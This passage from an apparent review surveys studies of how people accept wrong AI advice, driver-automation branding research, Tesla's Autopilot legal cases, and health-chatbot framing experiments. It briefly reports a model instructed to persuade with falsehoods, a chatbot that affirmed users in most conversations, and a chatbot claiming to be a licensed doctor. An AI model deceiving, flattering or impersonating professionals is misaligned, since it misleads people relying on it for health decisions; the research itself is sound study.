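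Nobody told participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94 per cent of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Its messages were also about four times as long as the human advisors', so the difference could come from the perceived source or from the arguments. About half of the people with human advisors wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and they changed their answers about as often as the rest (51 and 47 per cent), which is some evidence for the arguments.

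The correct explanation matters mainly because it affects which remedy to choose. If people defer to anything they take for a machine, changing the presentation might reduce *r*. If fluent but wrong information misleads people who cannot check it, reducing errors and making answers easier to check should help more, and a plain name offers little protection.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who doubts an answer can also decline to act on it, as when a parent who is unsure of a dose rings a pharmacist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that the option of an AI answer almost eliminated this restraint. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose details that a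 language model called Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Participants never saw the model's name and could always decline to answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The live system had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent and people who could consult it declined 3 per cent.

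The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were correct on 9.2 per cent of questions, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without AI. The wrong advice must therefore have replaced some answers people would have got right, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have left blank. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

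Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first of these, people with access to AI consulted it on 5.44 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.93 when it was, and their share of right answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Those with money at stake still declined only 2 per cent of the questions. On those averages they lost about 6 cents a question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

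Reminders of the payment before every question helped a little. With these reminders and money at stake, people declined 8 per cent of questions with AI and 41 per cent without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. People with AI declined 7 per cent of questions when money was at stake and 1 per cent when it was not. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments supported this. Stakes made people somewhat more careful with or without AI, but those with AI declined far fewer questions to begin with.

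Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the loss of restraint cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing this. Someone who has found chatbots mostly reliable has a reason to accept an answer about a turtle, especially when a mistake costs 10 cents at most. The experiments show that people do worse when they follow a bad system, but not that they were unreasonable to follow it. Zwaan's objection also applies here, since no one received the same wrong answers from a person. It remains unclear whether people would be as quick to accept a wrong answer about a child's medicine.

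### Learning from a system's errors

People have to find out that a system is repeatedly wrong before they can stop following it for that reason. Jones and colleagues tested this in another experiment with 420 students. Some of the students discussed five questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four discussions, the assigned answers were either all right or all wrong. On the fifth question, the student had already given the right answer, with 95 per cent confidence on average, and the model always argued for the wrong one.

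| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% switched to the wrong answer | 21% switched |
| Students received no feedback | 38% switched | 48% switched |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference, and nearly half of the students who had received four wrong answers in a row accepted a fifth wrong answer. With feedback, students became much warier of the model that had been wrong and more willing to believe the one that had been right. This suggests how algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation might both occur, since people began with high trust in the model and lost it only when they could see its errors.

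Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. Ordinary chatbots do not usually have such instructions, so the percentages probably overstate how often people give up a firm belief because of an accidental error. Other students saw only a single line in which "the LLM Assistant" gave its answer, without any argument. On the last question, 17 per cent of them switched away from a correct and confident belief, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation.

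A parent who gives a child the wrong dose may get no clear feedback, because the child can recover or get worse for many other reasons. The parent would then be like the students who never learned the correct answers.

### When right answers do not get through

People also fail to benefit from good advice, which is hard to explain if they simply obey AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Participants were randomly assigned to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

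Tested alone, the models identified the right conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than people who used other sources.

Participants would have scored far higher if they had copied the answers the models gave on their own. Bean and colleagues attribute the gap to the interaction between people and models. Participants may have left out important symptoms, the models may have given worse answers in conversation, or participants may not have followed a correct suggestion. The overall scores do not separate these possibilities, so they cannot be used to estimate *r* or *a*. Participants were also judging invented cases, and might describe their own symptoms more carefully.

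The result still complicates every proposal to limit errors. A developer that tests a model alone could report an error rate of about 5 per cent in identifying medical conditions, while people using the model get most of them wrong. The models were general-purpose, so a rule for products that claim medical expertise would not have covered them.

### What people ask ordinary chatbots to decide

Records of everyday use show that people give general-purpose chatbots authority that no maker has claimed for them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied personal questions with no agreed right answer. They count a request as oracle use when the user asks the chatbot to supply the interpretation, verdict, decision or wording. Asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair counts, but asking what might make such criticism fair or unfair does not. A language model sorted the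 messages into these categories, and its labels agreed substantially with those of two human annotators.

The researchers examined about 68,000 public prompts and 140,000 messages that 52 volunteers donated from their own accounts. In both sets of public prompts, over 90 per cent of the personal questions about how to understand people or judge conduct asked for a verdict, compared with about 45 per cent of questions about what to do. Among the volunteers, the oracle share of these requests rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind of request they made most often.

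Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a personal decision with either an AI or what they thought was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0 per cent of messages to the AI and 11.1 per cent of messages to the supposed human. Both were actually language models, one of them playing a person, and they may have written differently, so the gap may reflect their replies as well as people's beliefs about AI. Within the AI group, people who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to make oracle requests.

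These records are useful because people wrote most of the messages for their own purposes, not for an experiment. But the logs don't show whether people followed the advice. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the logs look the same whether they then resign or stay. Since the questions have no right answer, nobody can calculate *r* from them either. The volunteers were also unusual, because the researchers accepted only regular users who already took personal matters to a chatbot.

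### More trust, same decision

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted an AI adviser more than a human one but did not act differently. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone which kind of adviser they would have. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

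Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more rational and convincing by similar amounts. But they offered an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely if the AI and human advisers had the same effect as if their effects differed. The evidence that talking to the AI had no effect compared with talking to nobody was weaker, as the data were only a little over twice as likely if that was true as if it was false.

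Trust ratings again did not predict behaviour, but this null result is weak evidence about whether people resist bad advice, because the AI rarely challenged them. When it suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, and in 87 per cent of conversations it affirmed what the person was doing. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it moved towards the user's view. The experiment would have been a much better test of the AI's influence if the AI had argued for giving £97, or for giving nothing.

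### Estimating *r* for a plain system

In experiments with planted errors, chatbots and other AI systems without a special title or logo led a substantial share of people to accept wrong answers, including physicians and students who had first answered correctly. These results provisionally favour a limit that also covers systems without such framing. The share of total harm that such systems cause remains unknown, because researchers chose the questions, decided how often the system would be wrong and, in some cases, told it to persuade.

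A better estimate would come from a trial in which ordinary users bring realistic questions to a plainly presented chatbot that is wrong about as often as current systems. Participants would be free to check other sources or decline to answer, and mistakes would have consequences for them. One group would have no AI, and another would get the chatbot's answers but be told they came from a human adviser. Only some participants would record an answer before seeing the advice, so that researchers could measure how much the advice changed people's answers and whether committing to an answer first made them more resistant to it.

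Such a trial would have to be large. In Qazi's trial, 22 physicians received three wrong recommendations each, or 66 chances to accept an error. If *r* were about 0.35, a comparison between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so it could miss a considerable difference between an AI label and a human one. With 1,000 people in each group and two wrong answers per person, the margin would be about 3 points. Both margins would be somewhat wider in practice, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Another group of the same size could receive the same answers under a hospital's name, and the difference in *r* between that group and the plain chatbot's users would be the effect of the name.

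## Whether product names and marketing change behaviour: evidence from driver assistance

Road-safety researchers have run an experiment of this kind on cars, describing the same system under two names. A car with partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, controls its own speed and lane position under certain conditions, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over without warning.

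### One car under two names

For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, DC, area who had never driven a car with partial automation. They all drove the same 2018 Cadillac, equipped with the system Cadillac sells as Super Cruise. The researchers covered the logos and told half of the drivers that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and the other half that it was called "DriveAssist". In each half, some drivers read a booklet, some watched a video and some rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system.

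Both sets of materials included all the important safety information, and neither contained anything false. The DriveAssist materials emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials emphasised what the system could do. The DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, and the AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with hands behind head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video spoke energetically until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat tone. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher dramatically lifted his hands from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

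Afterwards, all but two of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at any time. But when the researchers described eight situations that might end in a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident in all eight that the system would avoid a collision without the driver's help. The system would probably have failed in most of them. Of 18 other situations, mostly about speed and steering, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in seven and more confident, but not significantly, in the other 11. Drivers in this group were also more willing to eat, hold a phone or drive faster than usual with the system on.

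The AutonoDrive group was more confident both where the system worked and where it did not. In Lee and See's terms, the materials raised trust without making it more specific.

Each driver then used the system for about 31 miles of motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. The researchers coded hand and foot positions from four two-minute stretches of video, and timed how long drivers took to grasp the wheel when the system unexpectedly disengaged. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the branding had no effect.

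| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 81% | 61% | .028 |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 88% | 77% | .014 |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 70% | 54% | .013 |
| Drivers who took over 5 seconds to respond when the system disengaged | 23% | 6% | no test reported |

The branding did not affect every behaviour. Both groups used the system for 92 to 93 per cent of the route and drove at similar speeds, and the difference in foot position was not significant in the first stretch.

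### How much of this was over-reliance

Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. Hands in the lap therefore indicate confidence in the system, which may be justified while it works. To measure something like *r*, researchers have to observe drivers when the system stops working.

The disengagement came closest to this. Near the end of the outward route, the system reached the edge of the area it could handle and returned control to the driver with a beep and a flashing red light. The researchers had set a four-second limit for an appropriate response, and by that measure the branding had no significant effect (*p* = .22). The five-second figures come from roughly nine slow drivers in the AutonoDrive group and two in the other. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which sponsored the study, lists the slow responses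 as a key finding in its fact sheet but does not mention the non-significant test.

The test may also have missed a real effect. The researcher often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short, and some drivers may have waited because they expected the researcher to say something. An earlier simulator study in Germany (Körber, Baseler and Bengler, 2018) did find slower responses. As Singer and Jenness summarise it, drivers read introductory material that either promoted or lowered their trust in a more advanced system, one that drives itself under limited conditions and may ask the driver to take over. Those whose material promoted trust looked away from the road for longer, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. The simulator allowed a test too dangerous for a public road, but because the drivers were in no danger, they may have taken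 more risks than they would in traffic.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a name. Singer and Jenness varied the name together with the wording, pictures, tone of voice and the demonstrator's behaviour. Drivers given an AutonoDrive demonstration kept their hands off the wheel especially often, so some may have copied what they saw. The format of the training also affected behaviour. Drivers who had a demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals 79 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those who watched a video. This gap was larger than the one between the two brands. Drivers who had a demonstration were also the least likely to respond within four seconds when the system disengaged. Yet the format made little difference to what drivers believed the system could do.

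After the drive, 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 per cent of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group as a whole still overestimated the system more than the DriveAssist group did. This is some evidence that recognising an exaggerated name does not fully protect people from its effect, though the researchers did not report whether the 42 per cent were also the ones who overestimated the system.

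### Whether experience corrects the impression

Driving the car made people more confident in the system, including about things it could not do. Before the drive, 27 per cent of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high; afterwards, 62 per cent did. The number of collision questions with a significant difference between the groups fell from eight out of eight to three, but only because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on the same experiment, reports that most of the differences in expectations persisted after the drive.

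In a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, experience had the opposite effect. They gave 51 people a description of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The description was either correct, left out the system's problems or exaggerated them. Over three drives in six weeks, the groups' beliefs became more accurate, and the people whose description had left out the problems ended up with the least trust. Singer and Jenness attribute the contrast to what the drivers encountered. Their own participants drove on a quiet motorway in good weather and rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong, so a pleasant half-hour may have raised their opinion of the system in general. Similarly, the students who argued with a language model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became warier of a bad adviser only when they learned the correct answers.

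Even clear feedback may change how much people say they trust a system before it changes how they behave. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) first led 42 people to trust an automated car too much or too little, then showed them 30 videos in which the system was accurate 95, 80 or 70 per cent of the time. Participants' reported trust soon followed the system's accuracy in both groups, but their behaviour still depended on their initial trust. If this holds for other systems, customers might describe a product more modestly after its maker tones down the marketing, but keep using it as before.

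### What a name suggests without the marketing

Surveys can separate the name from the rest of the marketing, but they measure what people think rather than what they do. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, each of whom answered questions about two of five real Level 2 systems. The drivers heard only the systems' names, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Forty-eight per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the others. Six per cent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 per cent for the other names.

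Some respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the difference. The survey also suggests that names can lead people to underestimate a system. One of the other four names was "Super Cruise". That system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but at least two thirds of those asked did not think this was safe.

Plainer names may help people understand their role as drivers, but the evidence is thin. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of a German road research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode" and short reminders such as "Please supervise and correct". The other saw marketing-style names such as "Premium Cruise" and no reminders. The first group answered 73 per cent of questions about the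 driver's role correctly, and the second 50 per cent. On questions about which activities the driver was allowed to do, such as watching a film, the groups scored 53 and 44 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The reminders may account for most of the difference in understanding the driver's role, and the study did not test participants while driving.

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable" (2024)* found that the label "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged particular situations, such as a car parking itself. The label did make the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent. Because each story told participants that they trusted or relied on the AI's suggestion, the study could not test whether the label would make them follow it.

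This evidence may understate or overstate the effect of names on ordinary buyers. The drivers in Singer and Jenness's experiment had just received complete and accurate training, but *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that most drivers get no formal instruction and learn by trial and error. A name could matter more to someone who has read nothing else. But buyers also hear about their cars from friends, dealers and the news, and any of these could matter more than the name.

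### California's case against Tesla

In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, decided that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" broke state law. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that Tesla had used both names on its website since May 2021. Tesla also wrote there that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this or when the DMV made its decision.

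In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, an administrative law judge concluded that a reasonable consumer would probably believe, wrongly, that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's constant attention. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

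This reasoning concerns what consumers would believe, so the DMV could win without showing that the names changed how anyone drove. Teoh's survey is therefore more relevant to the legal question than data on where drivers put their hands and feet. The experiment is more relevant to the argument that a maker can correct the impression a bold name gives by providing accurate instructions. IIHS notes that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature. Singer and Jenness gave everyone accurate instructions, but the two groups still formed different beliefs about what the car could do.

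Tesla had defended the names on other grounds. It argued that the DMV had known about them since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by taking no action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also argued that the case violated its constitutional right to free speech.

On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But it is also contesting the DMV's false advertising ruling in court. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* describes a complaint, dated 13 February, that disputes the DMV's proof about consumers.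 According to ArcaMax, Tesla wants to regain the right to use both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

*What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a survey of 2,186 people for the UK Department for Transport, tested the word "(Supervised)", which Tesla had added to the name "Full Self-Driving". The word made little difference to what people thought about how much attention they had to pay or who was legally responsible. It did reduce mistakes about specific activities, such as whether a driver could use a handheld phone. The people who claimed to know most about self-driving cars were typically the ones who overestimated them. More than half of respondents also wrongly described what "Lane Keeping Assist" does, despite its plain name.

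### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The name also came up in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV that two people were standing beside. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

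In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyer had argued that choosing the word "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla later objected that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected this argument when she upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

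Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states asked the court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026.

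The verdict is poor evidence about the effect of a name. Nobody can know whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road if Tesla had called the system "DriveAssist", and people drop and reach for phones in ordinary cars too. It can be hard even to prove who saw the marketing. In a separate case, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that a group of Tesla owners could not sue together over claims about self-driving. The reason, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, was a lack of proof that they had all seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. The owners have asked the full court to reconsider.

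### From cars to chatbots

Some of what happened in the Cadillac could easily happen with the hospital's assistant. Nearly all the drivers knew that they were responsible, but they could not tell from this which tasks the system would fail at. A parent may likewise know that a chatbot can be wrong without knowing which questions it will get wrong. A driver who finds that a car steers well on a straight road may also expect it to slow down for a curve, and a parent who gets the right visiting hours from the assistant may also trust it about doses.

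The tasks are less alike. Drivers have to pay attention continuously and may have only a few seconds to react, so a flattering name can do harm by letting their attention drift. A parent reads one answer and can usually take a minute to check it against the bottle. The parent's error would be to misjudge the answer, and marketing that makes drivers inattentive may not make readers too trusting. The drivers were also new to partial automation, while many people have used chatbots for years and may pay little attention to what a hospital calls one.

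However, if a name does make people accept more wrong answers, the effect could last longer with a chatbot than with a car, because drivers get clearer feedback. A driver can see a car drift out of its lane, and Super Cruise beeps and flashes when it gives up control. A chatbot's wrong answers look like its right ones, and users may never discover the mistakes.

An experiment could settle much of this by separating the effects of the name and the introduction, which Singer and Jenness varied together. Researchers would give one chatbot two names, such as "ClinicalExpert" and "HealthChat", and two introductions that state the same facts, one emphasising what it does well and the other its limits. Participants in all four combinations would receive the same answers, a few of them wrong, and could check a medicine's leaflet before choosing a dose. The researchers would record *r*, *a* and how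 often people opened the leaflet.

If the grander name raised *r* from 0.35 to 0.42, the researchers would need about 750 people under each name, with one wrong answer per person, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The same 1,500 people could test the introductions equally well, since half would read each one. If only the introduction mattered, a maker could comply with a rule about titles, like the one Roberts proposes, and still mislead people just as much. In a second session, half of the participants would first learn which of their earlier answers were wrong. This would show whether feedback removes the effect or only changes what people say about the chatbot.

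## Whether expert labels and institutional backing make false answers more accepted

With a chatbot, researchers can keep the advice almost the same and change who seems to be giving it. None of the experiments below showed that a professional title or an institution's name makes people accept more wrong answers from a system they know to be artificial. Supporters of the claimed-authority view would expect that effect. In one experiment, people were far better at rejecting wrong advice when it came in an official voice, though there are reasons to doubt that a hospital's logo would help a parent reject wrong advice in the same way.

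### An official voice and a colleague's story

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) tested 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women, called Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), advise households in their own communities on pregnancy, birth and vaccination. They had 15 years' experience on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

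The researchers showed them mock-ups of WhatsApp chats with four chatbots. Asked when a baby should have the BCG vaccine, the neutral "Info-Bot" replied that it should be given at birth, or within a year if missed. "ASHA-Bot" added that 84 per cent of ASHAs in the area give it at birth. "ASHA-Friend-Bot" attributed the advice to Radhika, a local ASHA. "Health-Dept-Bot" displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines.

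Each ASHA first chose the chatbot she preferred from each of two pairs. The peer-story chatbot won 53 of its 61 comparisons, the one that reported what peers do won 36, the neutral one won 22 and the official one won 11. Many ASHAs normally ask a colleague before a supervisor, and several said they could ask the peer-story chatbot embarrassing questions. One complained that the official chatbot seemed to be "checking me instead of helping me".

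Each ASHA then read four answers and said whether she would follow them. Two were about routine matters, such as vaccination dates, and two were about contested situations where the protocol was clear but hard to carry out, such as a family refusing to let a woman give birth in a health facility. About half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how many the ASHAs accepted, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

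| Framing | Routine, right advice | Routine, wrong advice | Contested, right advice | Contested, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| What peers do | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Health department | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

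Across both kinds of scenario, *r* was 0.55 for the neutral chatbot, 0.94 for the peer stories and 0.08 for the official voice. The share of right answers accepted, *a*, hardly differed, at 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90 respectively. The ASHAs accepted nearly all of the official voice's right advice and rejected nearly all of its wrong advice, so it did not make them suspicious of everything.

ASHAs accepted significantly more wrong advice from the peer stories (*p* = .025) and significantly less from the official voice (*p* = .030) than from the neutral chatbot. The official voice also widened the gap between their responses to right and wrong advice (*p* = .040). The peer stories narrowed it, but not significantly (*p* = .095). How often ASHAs rejected right advice did not differ significantly between presentations.

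The paper reports these same *p*-values for routine and contested scenarios, but the estimates behind them match only the routine counts. If each decision is treated as independent, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives *p*-values of about .002 for the peer stories and .014 for the official voice in the contested scenarios. Both effects therefore appear in both kinds of scenario. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of training for similar health workers, summarises the finding as over-reliance on stories in highly ambiguous situations, but the ASHAs also accepted 18 of 20 wrong stories about routine matters.

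In interviews, the ASHAs described different reactions to the two voices. The official style made one of them slow down and compare the answer with what she already knew, and she noticed the mistake. Another read a peer story advising that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard of this rule, but she assumed it was a recent update because a colleague at her health centre had supposedly given the same advice.

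### Why the official voice may have helped

The framings also changed what the wrong answers claimed. When a family resisted a birth in a health facility, the official chatbot's wrong answer was that state guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist. The ASHAs had trained on official guidance, so they could recognise this as false. The peer-story version was that a colleague had stopped trying to persuade such a family. That might well be true, and their training gave them no grounds to reject it.

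The official voice may therefore have protected the ASHAs because they knew the authority's rules. A parent doesn't know the hospital's rules on children's doses, so falsely claiming that a wrong dose follows them could make it more convincing. If this explanation is right, an official voice would help trained staff catch errors but do little for the public, or even make things worse for them.

The numbers are also small. ASHAs accepted only 2 of the 25 wrong answers in the official voice, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 25 per cent. Even 25 per cent is well below the neutral chatbot's 55 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers drew each answer at random from a set of five questions, and the questions were not perfectly balanced across the chatbots. If the official chatbot happened to present more of the obvious errors, it would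 look more protective than it was.

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for ASHAs to trust their peers, who know which advice families will accept. But a chatbot can imitate a colleague without being accountable like one. They suggest that chatbots use peer stories when someone is exploring a subject, and switch to an official voice with a cited guideline when the person is about to give a dose or make a referral. They haven't tested this, and they note that people might get used to the official voice and stop pausing at it. Repetition could also make the voice seem more legitimate, and people might then begin to accept its errors too.

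For safety standards, the peer stories may be the more troubling result. ASHA-Friend-Bot claimed only the expertise of a fellow health worker, yet its users accepted almost every error. A rule limited to systems with official or professional branding would not cover it.

### Professional titles

People find medical advice more credible when they think it comes from a human professional. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two preregistered studies in which 2,280 participants saw identical advice attributed to an AI, a human physician, or a physician working with AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was attributed to AI, even alongside a physician.

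The same penalty applies to doctors who use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at an average of 3.85 when the description did not mention AI, 3.71 when it said the physician used AI only for administration, and 3.58 when it said the physician used AI for treatment. A maker that wants people to follow its chatbot's advice may therefore gain by hiding that the advice comes from a chatbot, as happened when the Character.AI chatbot claimed to be a licensed doctor.

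A professional title seems to do much less for a system that people know is artificial. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) describes a July 2025 experiment that randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to read advice from one of three sources: a licensed human nurse; an "AI nurse", described as a system custom-trained on medical data to simulate a health professional; or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

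| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should take it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The human nurse scored significantly higher than either AI on all three measures, and the two AIs did not differ significantly from each other. Inattention cannot explain the lack of a significant difference between the AIs, because the researchers had removed everyone who failed to identify the source correctly. Given the margin of error on the credibility scores, the title could still have added less than a tenth of a point.

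This is good evidence that the title did not make accurate advice more credible, but it doesn't show how the title affects *r*, because none of the health advice in the risk scenarios was wrong. Participants were also judging what a fictional patient should do. And the study compared an unknown specialist with ChatGPT, a famous generalist whose reputation may have made up for its lack of a title.

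Whether advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. People found advice to go to an emergency room for chest discomfort more credible than advice to treat it as acid reflux, although both were accurate for the patients described. They rated unexpected advice 0.48 points less credible in this high-risk scenario and 0.20 points less credible in a low-risk one about diet. These gaps did not differ significantly between the human nurse, the AI nurse and ChatGPT. If the same holds for false advice, an error that sounds like common sense could be more dangerous than a surprising one, whatever title the system has.

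The title of nurse may matter more to people who are sceptical of doctors. Such participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but showed no such tendency with ChatGPT. They may be looking for medical knowledge without a medical institution behind it. But the correlation is weak and comes from an exploratory analysis.

### Labels on inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether source labels change how people rate inaccurate answers. They took 150 medical questions from a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them as well. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each of the model's answers. The researchers recruited 300 people for three experiments, but only the last, with 100 people, assigned labels at random. Before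 rating ten answers, each of these people read that all ten came from the same source, which was either a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI.

The labels had little effect overall. People trusted the model's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had written them than when they thought an AI had (*p* = .013), but the researchers found no such effect for its inaccurate answers (*p* = .49). Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the claimed-authority concern that a doctor's title makes people more likely to trust bad advice.

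That would be surprising, since another of the experiments suggests that people could not easily tell the two kinds of answer apart. Ninety-six people rated answers with no label and judged 87 per cent of the inaccurate ones valid, compared with 95 per cent of the accurate ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. A simpler explanation is that the labelled experiment was too small. About 33 people saw each label, and each rated only three or four inaccurate answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The "inaccurate" answers also included some that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate.

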